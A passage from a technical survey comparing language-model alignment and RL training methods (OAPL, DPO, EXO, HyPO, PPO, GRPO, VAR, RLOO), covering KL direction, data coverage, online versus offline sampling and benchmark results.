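$$\delta\, \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

to the update, which is SFT on the stored responses with a weight of $\delta$. Yao and colleagues read this term as a penalty for leaving the policy that produced the data. The original method has no KL penalty, so under the consistency theorem it would not keep the optimal policy in place. Cao and colleagues analyse a version that includes one.

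Setting the combined update to zero for a policy with one score per response shows where the caution comes from. The solution satisfies

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\Big[r(x,y) - \delta\, \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\Big]\Big)$$

The policy behaves as if $\delta\pi/\mu$ had been subtracted from each response's reward. This deduction is small for responses that are common in the data and large for those that have high probability under the policy but are rare in the data.

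In the example with $\delta = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1$, C's final probability drops from 0.318 to 0.279 if C makes up 10% of the data, as under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It drops to 0.127 if the data contain A, B and C in the proportions 0.5, 0.49 and 0.01. The deduction lowers the expected reward if C's reward is correct, but it also limits how much the policy favors a response that is rare in the data and scored too high by mistake.

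Cao and colleagues connect this to offline reinforcement learning, where such caution is called pessimism. They show that, under some conditions, training with the lowered baseline is equivalent to a game in which the policy maximises its reward while an opponent picks the least favourable reward function that still fits the data. Their guarantee then compares the trained policy with any policy that the data cover well, and the data no longer have to cover all the others.

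In the theory, $\delta$ shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts. With 10,000 prompts and eight responses to each, it would be about 0.004, so $\pi^*$ barely changes. The proof also requires that the model can represent any geometric mixture of two policies it can represent, which nobody can check for a language model.

### OAPL on mathematics and code

*LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell and colleagues, 2026) compares regression on old samples with GRPO. Its algorithm, OAPL, uses A*-PO's loss but regularises towards the sampling policy instead of a fixed reference. An inference server generates groups of responses with a frozen copy of the model while the trainer fits the regression to them. The server receives the new weights every $L$ updates, and the old data are then discarded.

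The mathematics experiments used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model, with eight responses per prompt and up to 16,384 tokens in each. OAPL refreshed its sampling policy every 50 updates. The GRPO baseline used importance weights and samples at most one update old, so OAPL trained on much staler data. Over three runs of each method, OAPL had higher accuracy on all three sets of 2025 competition problems (AIME, HMMT and BRUMO), whether the model had one, five or ten attempts at each problem. The entropy of GRPO's outputs collapsed during training, while OAPL's did not, which may explain OAPL's lead when the model had several attempts. OAPL also learned stably with refreshes every 100 updates.

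The scores are averages of each run's best checkpoint. Ritter and colleagues also picked OAPL's settings as the best of four combinations, while GRPO ran with the usual clipping range of 0.2. Both choices make the size of the gap somewhat less certain, but neither would explain why training remained stable on samples 50 or 100 updates old.

The code experiment used even older samples. A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 answered every training prompt eight times, then trained for one pass of about 400 updates without new samples. The improved model answered 4,000 of the prompts again, and training continued for four more passes. On 279 problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the final model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, a public model that other researchers had trained from the same starting point with a modified GRPO.

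OAPL used about 200,000 responses and DeepCoder about 650,000, or 580,000 if DeepCoder's shorter early responses count as half. Ritter and colleagues could not reproduce DeepCoder's published accuracy of 60.6% and compared against their own lower measurement. They also reported the best of OAPL's four final checkpoints. These details cannot explain such a large difference in sample count, but the two projects differed in more than the loss.

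The OAPL experiments differ slightly from the derivation because they use two values of $\beta$, 1 to estimate the soft value and 0.001 in the loss. For a group of eight answers, four right with reward 1 and four wrong with reward 0, the estimate at $\beta = 1$ is 0.62, but the soft value for $\beta = 0.001$ is 0.9993. The right answers therefore start with a weight of 0.38 and the wrong ones with −0.62, which is closer to RLOO's even split than to the weights of 0.0007 and −0.9993 from the derivation.

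By the consistency theorem, this version would move the policy away from the optimum for $\beta = 0.001$ even if training reached it. At that optimum, every response would have an advantage of 0.38, and the update would pull the policy back towards the sampling policy, as lowering the baseline does. The penalty is weak, because a response's log-probability must change by 100 nats to shift its weight by 0.1. It is not negligible, because in a 16,000-token answer that takes an average change of only 0.006 per token. The experiments are therefore good evidence for regularised regression on stale data, but weaker evidence that it reaches $\pi^*$.

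### KARL and search agents

*KARL* (2026), a Databricks report, applies OAPL to agents that answer questions by searching a document collection over many steps. In each iteration, the model, initially GLM 4.5 Air, wrote new training questions and attempted each one eight times. The researchers removed questions on which all attempts succeeded or all failed, then trained on the stored attempts. No experiment used more than three iterations. The two training tasks were finding one entity that meets several conditions (BrowseComp-Plus) and writing a report on biomedical findings (TREC-Biogen). The researchers used four other search tasks only for testing.

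| Model | BrowseComp-Plus | TREC-Biogen | Mean of the four other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 Air | 44.7 | 66.0 | 51.2 |
| Trained on BrowseComp-Plus | 59.6 | 68.0 | 51.3 |
| Trained on TREC-Biogen | 42.2 | 85.0 | 53.3 |
| Trained on both | 58.5 | 80.2 | 53.7 |

For the model trained on both tasks, the average over all six tasks rose from 52.6 to 58.9, with most of the gain on the two training tasks. For TREC-Biogen, the question writer also saw examples from the 65 test questions, and the researchers then removed duplicates and paraphrases. The gain was 2.5 points on the other four tasks, which are a cleaner test of general search ability.

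Results kept improving with more iterations. After three iterations, the TREC-Biogen specialist reached 85.0, and its best of two attempts was better than the original model's best of sixteen.

*KARL* also compares joint training with distillation, in which SFT teaches one model to imitate the two specialists. Both approaches scored about the same on the training tasks. On the other four tasks, combining more parallel attempts raised the distilled model's score only from 59.4 to 59.6, while the jointly trained model reached 62.7 with ten attempts. The specialists were also trained with OAPL, so the comparison tests how to combine two skills, not whether regression beats SFT on the same data. The main results don't include a GRPO run either.

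Very long searches required a further departure from the derivation. The agent summarises its history when the history grows too long, and training splits the search into segments at those points. Each segment receives the reward of the whole search and the soft value of the original question. In the exact equation, the log-ratios of all the segments sum to $(r - V^*)/\beta$. Here each segment has that full amount as its target, so the targets for a three-segment search sum to three times the exact value.

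## What is lost when the direction of the KL changes or sampling stops

Training data never contain every possible response, and the network may be unable to represent $\pi^*$. The result of training therefore depends on whether the loss follows the forward or the reverse KL, and on whether the model keeps generating new responses.

### Two routes to the same policy

Take a policy with one adjustable score per response. A gradient step on the forward KL changes each score by $\pi^* - \pi$. A policy-gradient step changes it by $\pi\,(R - \bar{R})$, where $\bar{R}$ is the policy's average penalised reward. From $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the three-response example, at $\beta = 1$, the changes are:

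| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | −0.285 | 0.067 | 0.218 |
| Policy gradient | −0.30 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

The policy gradient favours B, which is only decent but four times as common as C. The forward KL favours C, which is good but rare, because it compares C's probability directly with the target's 0.318.

A smaller $\beta$ widens the difference. At $\beta = 0.25$, $\pi^*$ gives C a probability of 0.93 and B 0.07. The forward-KL changes become −0.50, −0.33 and 0.83, so B loses probability from the first step. The policy gradient's first step is the same as before, because the KL penalty has no gradient at $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. That step makes B more likely, and later steps have to reverse this.

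The forward KL's advantage holds only on average, because a batch of stored reference samples that lacks C contains no push towards it.

### When the model cannot represent the target

Both routes end at $\pi^*$ if the model can represent it. Suppose instead that the model is too limited to let the second word of an answer depend on the first. A prompt asks for a city, and the target assigns probability 0.6 to "New York" and 0.4 to "Los Angeles".

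The forward KL is infinite if the policy never gives an answer that the target gives, so the policy that minimizes it covers both cities. This policy matches the frequency of each word separately, which gives "New York" a probability of 0.36 and "Los Angeles" 0.16. The other 0.48 goes to "New Angeles" and "Los York". The reverse KL is infinite if the policy ever produces these mixtures, so the policy that minimizes it always answers "New York". Researchers call the forward KL mode-covering or mean-seeking and the reverse KL mode-seeking, where a mode is a cluster of likely responses.

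A language model can represent a distribution over two two-word city names, because its choice of second word depends on the first. But Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, cite a proof that language models cannot represent every distribution of the form $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}/Z$. They prefer the reverse KL because people use a model by sampling from it, so each sample should have high probability under the target distribution.

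The model's answers become less varied. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a small $\beta$ makes this loss of variety worse when the reward only marks answers as right or wrong. A model needs only one likely token at each position to produce the same right answer every time, but to spread its probability over all the right answers in the reference policy's proportions, it needs correct probabilities at every point where the answers branch.

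Suppose B and C are both right, and the best varied policy available to the model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.05, 0.76 and 0.19. At $\beta = 1$, this policy has an objective value of 0.46, compared with 0.08 for always answering B. At $\beta = 0.1$, always answering B has the higher value, 0.908 compared with 0.901, because the small gain in accuracy now outweighs the loss of variety.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) takes the opposite position from Ji and colleagues and tries to bring back the forward KL for reasoning tasks. Since nobody can sample from the target, it approximates the forward KL within each group of sampled answers. This can preserve several kinds of solution, but only those the policy still samples.

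The value of fresh samples also depends on whether the model can represent its target. *Towards Understanding the Benefits of Online Imitation Learning* studies students learning from an expert policy. When the student could represent the expert, offline training was enough to match the expert on Countdown (an arithmetic puzzle) and on reasoning tasks. The paper also proves that when the student cannot represent the expert, the information in the data limits how well offline imitation can do.

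### Which direction DPO follows

Maximising $J$ minimises the reverse KL from $\pi^*$. Ji and colleagues argue that DPO minimises the forward KL instead, and they propose Efficient Exact Optimization (EXO) to restore the original direction. Both losses start with $K$ responses from the reference policy and turn two sets of scores into distributions over them:

$$p_\pi(i) = \frac{(\pi(y_i)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i))^{\beta_\pi}}{\sum_j (\pi(y_j)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j))^{\beta_\pi}}, \qquad p_r(i) = \frac{e^{r_i/\beta_r}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\beta_r}}$$

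EXO minimises $\mathrm{KL}(p_\pi \| p_r)$, while a generalised DPO loss minimises $\mathrm{KL}(p_r \| p_\pi)$. The generalised loss becomes ordinary DPO, averaged over Bradley–Terry labels, when $K = 2$, $\beta_r = 1$ and $\beta_\pi = \beta$.

For a pair with a reward gap of 2 and $\beta = 1$, differentiating the two losses gives these pushes on the margin $m$:

| Margin $m$ | −4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
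| DPO, $\sigma(2) - \sigma(m)$ | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0 |
| EXO, $\sigma(m)\sigma(-m)(2 - m)$ | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 |

EXO barely corrects a policy that strongly favours the worse response. It shares this weakness with 2-GRPO, even though it trains on stored pairs.

Ji and colleagues prove that EXO's gradient approaches that of the reverse KL as $K$ goes to infinity, and that the generalised DPO gradient approaches that of the forward KL. The theorem does not cover DPO on pairs. We can check the difference with the one-parameter model used earlier to explain why a winner's probability can fall, in which $\theta$ adds nothing to A's score, $\theta$ to B's and $3\theta$ to C's. It cannot represent $\pi^*$. With pairs from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\beta = 1$, each loss has a different minimum:

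| Loss | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.264 | 0.394 | 0.342 |
| Reverse KL | 0.262 | 0.393 | 0.345 |
| DPO on pairs | 0.218 | 0.369 | 0.413 |

The two KL directions give nearly the same result here, and DPO's result matches neither. For ordinary DPO, "forward KL" describes how the loss treats each pair, but not the solution a limited model reaches.

Papers use the terms "forward KL" and "reverse KL" inconsistently. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) says that DPO uses the reverse KL, but this refers to the penalty $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi_{\text{ref}})$ in the original objective, not a distance from $\pi^*$. *f-PO* (2024), which derives EXO as one member of a larger family of losses, calls $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi^*)$ the forward KL.

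Ji and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared its summaries with those of the SFT model. With preference pairs, EXO won 83.0% of comparisons and DPO won 57.0%. These losses differ in more than the direction of the KL, because EXO also smooths the labels, which gives every pair a finite target margin. With scores from a reward model, EXO won 88.5%, generalised DPO 70.0% and PPO 77.0%. EXO and generalised DPO both have soft labels in this setting, so comparing them gives better evidence for the effect of direction.

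### A response missing from the data

Now remove C from the data and leave A and B in their original proportions of five to four. At $\beta = 1$ the methods differ in what they do with C:

| Method | A | B | C | $J(\pi)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | 0.215 | 0.467 | 0.318 | 0.844 |
| Reward-weighted SFT | 0.315 | 0.685 | 0 | 0.462 |
| DPO, if C stays at 0.1 | 0.284 | 0.616 | 0.1 | 0.711 |
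| DPO, if C rises to 0.9 | 0.032 | 0.068 | 0.9 | 0.099 |
| Regression with the true $V^*$ | 0.215 | 0.467 | 0.318 | 0.844 |
| Regression with $V$ estimated from the data | 0.284 | 0.616 | 0.1 | 0.711 |

Reward-weighted SFT puts all its probability on the responses it was trained on, and the resulting policy scores lower than the untrained reference, which scores 0.600. DPO fixes only the ratio of B's probability to A's, at 2.17. Its loss is the same whether C has a probability of 0.1, 0.9 or nearly zero, so C's probability depends on the network and the optimiser.

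Regression on rewards gives C the correct probability because the true soft value $V^*$ includes C's contribution. Once the loss has fixed A at 0.215 and B at 0.467, C must get the remaining 0.318. If two responses were missing, the loss would fix their total probability but not how it is split between them. In practice, $V^*$ has to be estimated from samples. If those samples also lack C, the estimate is 0.567 instead of 0.844, and C keeps exactly its reference probability. If training fits $V$ freely or uses the group mean, the regression leaves C's probability as undetermined as DPO does.

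On-policy training can find C by sampling it. A batch of 25 responses from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ contains C 93% of the time, and if C then receives its correct reward of 2, the updates move its probability towards 0.318. If C's reference probability were one in a million, it would probably never appear, and on-policy training would have no more information about C than offline training.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample based on the same gap. The reference policy gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each and never gives a third. The data contain one comparison, in which the first response is preferred to the second. DPO's loss approaches its minimum as the second response's probability goes to zero, so a policy that gives the third response 90% of the time and the first 10% scores as well on this loss as one that always gives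 the first. PPO cannot reach such a policy because the KL penalty is infinite on the third response.

Xu and colleagues use this to prove that every policy PPO can reach from a reward model fitted to the data also minimises DPO's loss, but that DPO's loss has other minima that PPO cannot reach. In a small test with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one response from 0.11 to 0.23 even though no comparison included it. The reward model also overrated some unseen responses, but PPO's explicit penalty kept their probabilities low.

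### Coverage

The counterexample relies on a response that always wins, which Bradley–Terry allows only if rewards are unbounded. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows that DPO can fail even when rewards are bounded and its implicit rewards are accurate on average over the data. In the proof, the reference policy gives one of three responses zero probability, and the implicit rewards of the other two are slightly too low. DPO's policy therefore gives those two a total probability below 1 and the rest to the third, so the KL divergence is infinite and $J$ is minus infinity.

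A real language model gives every text some probability, so the damage is finite, but it can still be large. If 1% of the probability goes to a response with a reference probability of $e^{-200}$, the KL divergence is about 1.9 nats, compared with 0.258 for $\pi^*$ in the example.

The general result depends on how well the data cover the policies that training might produce. Let $\kappa$ be the largest value of $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over a set of policies, and let $\epsilon$ be the average squared error of the learned reward on reference samples. Song and colleagues prove that the shortfall from $J(\pi^*)$ is at most of order

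$$\kappa \sqrt{\epsilon}$$

For DPO, $\kappa$ must cover every possible policy, a condition called global coverage. For RLHF with a reward model whose scores lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, $\kappa$ only needs to cover policies within a KL divergence of $2R_{\max}/\beta$ from the reference. An optimal policy stays within this limit because moving away from the reference gains at most $2R_{\max}$ in reward, and beyond the limit the KL penalty would exceed that gain. DPO has no such limit because its implicit rewards are unbounded.

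RLHF's condition is never stricter than DPO's, but it can still be weak protection. With $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the limit is 20 nats. A policy that always gives a single response with reference probability $e^{-20}$ is within that limit, so $\kappa$ is at least 485 million. The theorem shows a difference between the methods but doesn't explain how either works so well on long texts.

Song and colleagues also propose a compromise, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO). It trains on stored pairs with DPO's loss. It samples from the current policy only to measure and penalise the reverse KL from the reference, so it needs no reward model. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, HyPO raised the win rate judged by GPT-4 from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49. It still did worse than PPO did in results reported elsewhere.

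The missing-response example suggests why. With a small penalty, HyPO holds C at about 0.11. The penalty limits how far C drifts from the reference, but HyPO's new samples carry no rewards, so they provide no evidence that C is good.

The argument above treats the probability of an unseen response as unconstrained, but networks share parameters between responses. Song and colleagues give an example, similar to the one-parameter model, in which training on a preference for one response over another raises the probability of a third that appears in no comparison. If the third response really is the best, the winner's falling probability is a sign that DPO has extrapolated correctly.

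### Testing explanations for the online advantage

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, by Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, separates the effect of sampling from that of the loss by using IPO for both online and offline runs. In place of human judges, an 11-billion-parameter preference model labelled the offline data and later scored the results. In the online runs, a smaller preference model trained on the same labels judged new samples.

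At the same KL divergence from the SFT model, online training generally won more comparisons than offline training, and its peak win rate was higher on all four datasets. The gap was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for chat and harmlessness. Better tuning does not explain the gap, because the online runs used one fixed setting while the offline results came from a sweep over several.

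Tang and colleagues then tested five explanations.

The first possible explanation was better coverage. To test it, they saved every pair that an online run had generated, shuffled the pairs and trained offline on them. This barely helped, except on the chat data. Training on the same pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, so the order matters. Each pair has to be used while the policy still produces responses like it. A small amount of shuffling did no harm.

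This result shows that adding the responses that online training visits is not enough to make offline IPO match online training. It is consistent with the theory of Song and colleagues, because the saved pairs fall far short of covering every possible policy.

Higher-quality data did not help much either. Training offline on pairs from the final online policy, which had a very high win rate, produced a policy only slightly better than the SFT model. Pairs worked better when at least one response came from the SFT model, where training starts.

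Preference models were better judges than policies, which was another possible explanation. They classified 70–90% of the stored pairs correctly, while offline policies classified at most about 70%. But a policy's accuracy as a judge was only weakly related to the quality of its responses, since online policies classified the stored pairs no better than chance and still wrote better answers than the offline policies.

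Replacing IPO with SFT on the better response of each pair still left a gap between online and offline training on most datasets. But with SFT, training on the shuffled online data closely matched online training, so coverage may explain more of the gap when the loss has no term that lowers a response's probability. Scaling the policy from 770 million to 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap but did not close it.

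### When judging is easier than writing

It is not obvious why online training with a learned reward model would help more than DPO, since the reward model learns from the same comparisons and sampling from the policy adds no human judgements. If response C is missing from the comparisons, they do not determine its probability under DPO or its reward under the reward model.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that the two procedures have the same solutions if optimisation is exact and the reward model can represent the same reward functions as the policy's implicit rewards. With a reference policy, the model must also be able to represent the optimum. The result holds for any amount of data and any coverage.

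Their experiments still found a gap between offline and online training. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO for both the offline and the online runs. For online DPO, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst formed a new pair. The reward model started from the same checkpoint as the policy and was trained on the same comparisons. With equal numbers of gradient steps, online DPO clearly outperformed offline DPO. It also improved a model that had already finished offline DPO.

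Swamy and colleagues attribute this to a gap between generation and verification. Recognising a good summary may take a simpler function than writing one, and neural networks tend to learn simple functions from less data. Fitting a reward model first restricts the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas DPO must learn the policy directly. In the example, a simple rule that ranks B above A might also score C correctly.

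Several results fit this account. Reward models predicted held-out preferences better than policies trained as reward models did. A reward model much smaller than the policy chose the best of several summaries nearly as well as one the same size as the policy. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training made almost no difference, which counts against the idea that more samples simply make optimisation easier.

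They also looked for cases where the advantage should disappear. On two-word summaries, online DPO gained at most about one percentage point. The coverage explanation would also predict this, since there are far fewer possible two-word summaries to miss than full-length ones.

The second case is harder to explain by coverage alone. The summaries were still full-length, but they were scored with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a human-written reference summary. Judging a summary by this score requires knowing the reference text, which is also enough to write the summary. Online DPO gave no improvement here, although the space of possible summaries was as large as before, because the limit was what the reward model could learn.

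*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* shows that neither RLHF nor DPO is better in general. When the reward model and the policy have different limitations, any of RLHF, DPO and online DPO can perform best. Online DPO can outperform both RLHF and DPO when the reward model and policy can represent equivalent functions but neither can represent the truth. With limited data, if only a few features determine the true reward, RLHF can recover it from far fewer comparisons than DPO.

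### Fresh samples and forgetting

Sampling from the current policy also affects abilities that the training does not target. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or Countdown, and measured how much accuracy the models lost on other tasks. They lost more with SFT than with GRPO for a similar gain on the target task, whether the correct answers used for SFT came from a 70-billion-parameter model or the starting model. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference in most cases.

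Whether forward or reverse KL forgets less can depend on the shape of the policy. Chen and colleagues simulated both directions with bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for a new task. When the policy was a single curve, forward KL forgot less, as expected if it covers modes and reverse KL abandons them. Overlap with the old curve fell by 0.64 under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. When the policy had two curves, reverse KL moved one to the new task and left the other almost untouched, while under forward KL the overlap fell by 0.12.

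However, the simulation does not isolate the effect of the KL's direction. Forward-KL training used samples only from the new task, so the old knowledge was missing from its data, just as C was missing above.

Their later experiments suggest that fresh samples reduce forgetting. SFT caused much less forgetting when the model generated new answers at the start of each epoch than when all the answers came from the starting model. *RL's Razor* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing on-policy and offline training on science questions, each with and without negative examples. Sampling on-policy mattered more than using negative examples. Both on-policy methods reached the same accuracy with a smaller KL divergence from the base model, and that divergence predicted how much a model forgot.

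### Sampling again with DPO

If stale samples cause much of the trouble, DPO can train on new ones. We sample several responses from the current policy, label them with a reward model or a checker, and train on the resulting pairs with the usual loss. In the example, ten pairs from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ include C at least once 88% of the time, and enough labelled pairs then determine its ratio to A and B. This version of DPO is less simple because it needs generation during training and, usually, a reward model. The policy also drifts away from $\pi^*$ if each round uses the latest policy as its reference, as with repeated regression.

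Xu and colleagues tested how much this recovers by training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on a public preference dataset to put safety ahead of helpfulness. After DPO, the model gave safe answers 55.4% of the time. Adding SFT on the dataset's safe responses before DPO raised this to 71.8%, which suggests that part of the problem was the distance between the model and the data. Iterated DPO, which used new responses from the model, labeled by a reward model, reached 86.7% after one round and 99.7% after two. PPO, starting from the model with the extra SFT, reached 99.6%.

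Helpfulness did not recover in the same way. Its score was −2.96 after four rounds of iterated DPO and 4.47 after PPO. Iterated DPO also fell behind PPO on programming problems, even though test cases supplied nearly perfect labels. PPO differed from iterated DPO in both its loss and how often it drew new samples, so we cannot tell from these results which difference accounts for the remaining gap.

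## How the methods compare on preference benchmarks

Researchers usually compare alignment methods by training copies of one model with different losses and scoring their answers. Published rankings often conflict, partly because the scores measure different things.

### What the scores measure

A reward score is the average score that a reward model gives to a policy's answers on test prompts. A judged win rate is how often a language model such as GPT-4 prefers the policy's answer to an alternative, for example one written by a person. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard are public sets of prompts for measuring win rates. *AERO* (2026), a paper on collecting labels during online training, describes both sets. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 general instructions and compares each answer with one from GPT-4-Turbo, which is also the judge. Arena-Hard has 500 difficult prompts and compares each answer with one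 from an older version of GPT-4.

Reward models and language-model judges tend to rate longer answers higher. AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long, and the correction can be large. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), GRPO training made a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's answers 44% shorter. The model's raw win rate rose only from 69.38% to 72.20%, but its length-controlled win rate rose from 59.39% to 77.05%.

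A policy also learns to exploit the errors of the reward model it trains on, so a score from that model overstates the policy's quality. In the same Qwen3 experiment, GRPO's reward kept rising after step 150, but later checkpoints scored lower on AlpacaEval.

### VAR against DPO and GRPO

Du and colleagues tested VAR, their reward-weighted form of SFT, mainly by reward score. They trained ten Llama and Qwen2.5 models on 8,500 examples from OffsetBias, a preference dataset designed to counter common biases of reward models, and tested them on prompts from 8,200 conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained each model from both its pretrained version and an SFT version, which gives 20 comparisons with DPO. VAR scored higher in 19 of them, with a median lead of 4.5 points. The exception was Llama3.2-3B after SFT, where DPO scored 69.00 and VAR 68.52.

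The same reward model, OffsetBiasRM, supplied VAR's training weights and graded the results, whereas DPO was trained only on which answer in each pair had won. The grading therefore favours VAR to the extent that VAR's weights depend on the rewards, though VAR's estimate of $Z$ may largely prevent that dependence.

DPO's scores benefit from its longer answers. After SFT on Llama3.1-8B, DPO's answers were about twice as long as VAR's. When asked how to find a car's fuel capacity, the DPO model added irrelevant rules about storing gas and scored 60.75. VAR's two-sentence answer, which recommended the owner's manual, scored 31.69.

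Tuning is a more serious problem. Du and colleagues used the same two learning rates, $10^{-5}$ and $5 \times 10^{-6}$, for both methods, but a rate that suits weighted SFT may be too high for DPO. In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) searched over learning rates for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. DPO's best rate was $10^{-7}$ on all three of their tasks, which is 50 to 100 times lower than the rates Du and colleagues used.

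The best learning rate for Du and colleagues' models may differ, but their DPO runs show signs of poor training. On the Llama models, DPO's validation reward tended to fall from early in training. On Qwen2.5-32B, which they trained at reduced numerical precision, DPO scored 34.02, below the model's score of 37.27 before this training.

Du and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge, which avoids the shared reward model. They trained the instruct versions of three Llama models, which had already been through RLHF, and GPT-4o compared their answers with the preferred answers in the test data. The DPO-trained models won 29%, 66% and 49% of comparisons at 1B, 3B and 8B, while the VAR-trained models won 62%, 74% and 71%. The paper gives no win rates for the instruct models before this training, so VAR may have improved the models or DPO may have damaged them.

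The comparison with GRPO covers two models. For Llama, Du and colleagues compare VAR trained from the pretrained model, which scores 61.51, with GRPO trained after SFT, which scores 60.34. They trained GRPO after SFT because it was unstable otherwise. The table also includes their DPO scores and the score for VAR trained after SFT.

| Model and starting point | DPO | VAR | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
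| Qwen2.5-3B, pretrained | 63.17 | 67.25 | 68.23 |
| Llama3.2-3B, pretrained | 58.42 | 61.51 | – |
| Llama3.2-3B, after SFT | 69.00 | 68.52 | 60.34 |

On Llama, VAR and offline DPO both beat GRPO by eight points from the same starting point, so the GRPO run is probably a weak baseline. Du and colleagues do not give its group size, learning rate or reward model. Their table also lists the scores of Qwen2.5-0.5B for the untrained Llama model, apparently by mistake. This copying error changes the apparent gain from training by about one point but does not affect the final scores.

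VAR took 42 minutes per epoch on Qwen and 37 minutes on Llama, while GRPO took 2 hours 54 minutes and 3 hours 8 minutes. VAR was four to five times as fast per epoch, but its time excludes scoring the responses with the reward model.

Qwen2.5-7B was tested for general ability before and after training on 10,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. Its average score on four tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and reasoning was 61.80 before training, 57.44 after DPO and 68.42 after VAR. Coding accounts for 8.8 points of VAR's 11-point lead over DPO, because DPO cut the coding score from 64.63 to 33.54. Both methods lowered the school mathematics score from 86.13 to about 74.

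The two public chat benchmarks rank DPO and VAR differently. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rate was 4.01 before training, 8.73 after DPO and 8.26 after VAR. On Arena-Hard, the scores were 8.4, 8.6 and 10.8. At these win rates, the standard error is roughly 1.0 point for AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 prompts, and 1.3 points for Arena-Hard, which has 500, so neither result clearly shows which method is better.

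### DPO against PPO

In 2024, Xu and colleagues asked why DPO led academic benchmarks while products such as ChatGPT relied on PPO. They trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, a set of about 170,000 comparisons of assistant answers, and scored the resulting models' answers with a reward model that was not used in training. The SFT model scored 0.532, DPO 0.611, iterated DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer to DPO's in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied. Against iterated DPO, PPO won 36% of comparisons and lost 28%.

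The details of PPO made little difference on this task. A basic version with batches of 64 scored 0.706. Normalising the advantages, using larger batches and slowly updating the reference model raised the score to 0.718.

The same details also determined the ranking on programming problems. A 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model solved 38.6% of introductory problems after SFT, 18.0% after basic PPO and 44.4% after PPO with all three changes. Iterated DPO solved 34.2%, more than basic PPO but less than the tuned version. The ablation varied training settings for PPO but not for DPO.

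The choice of training pairs had a similar effect on DPO in the safety experiments. Starting from the model with extra SFT on safe responses, Xu and colleagues removed pairs in which both answers were unsafe. This raised DPO's rate of safe answers from 71.8% to 80.8% and its helpfulness score from −1.62 to 2.46. Also removing pairs in which both answers were safe raised the safety rate to 95.8% but lowered helpfulness to −2.86. Their final comparison with PPO uses this version, so the filtering partly explains DPO's low helpfulness there.

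Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, compared the two methods on the same five preference datasets, starting from Tülu 2 13B, an SFT version of Llama 2. DPO trained directly on each dataset's pairs, while PPO used a reward model trained on those pairs. PPO's average score across 11 benchmarks was higher for every dataset, by 0.1 to 1.2 points and by 0.7 on average.

PPO's 2.9-point lead over DPO in coding was consistent across the five datasets. Its 2.3-point lead in safety came almost entirely from one dataset of public chatbot votes, on which PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. DPO led by 2.5 points in truthfulness.

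Data mattered much more than the algorithm. Ivison and colleagues trained models with DPO on 14 different datasets, and the average score over all benchmarks ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 depending on the dataset. The SFT model scored 56.8, so training on some of the datasets lowered its score.

PPO's advantage was larger on AlpacaEval 2, at 3.4 points, but AlpacaEval results did not always match those of the other tests. Replacing PPO's reward model with a larger one trained on more varied data raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 26.1 to 31.6, while the average over all benchmarks fell from 62.2 to 61.8. In Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, Lambert, who co-wrote the study, describes the PPO models as "extremely yappy" even though they scored well on length-controlled AlpacaEval.

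### RLOO and REBEL

Ahmadian and colleagues argued in 2024 that PPO is more complicated than RLHF requires, and found that RLOO did better. Spangher and colleagues credit the argument but think the study's search over training settings was somewhat limited.

Gao and colleagues compared RLOO with REBEL, their regression method based on reward differences. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts and used GPT-4 to judge the summaries against human-written ones. The table gives win rates in percent for three model sizes.

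| Method | 1.4B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 24.9 | 28.2 | 45.2 |
| DPO | 42.7 | 53.7 | 68.4 |
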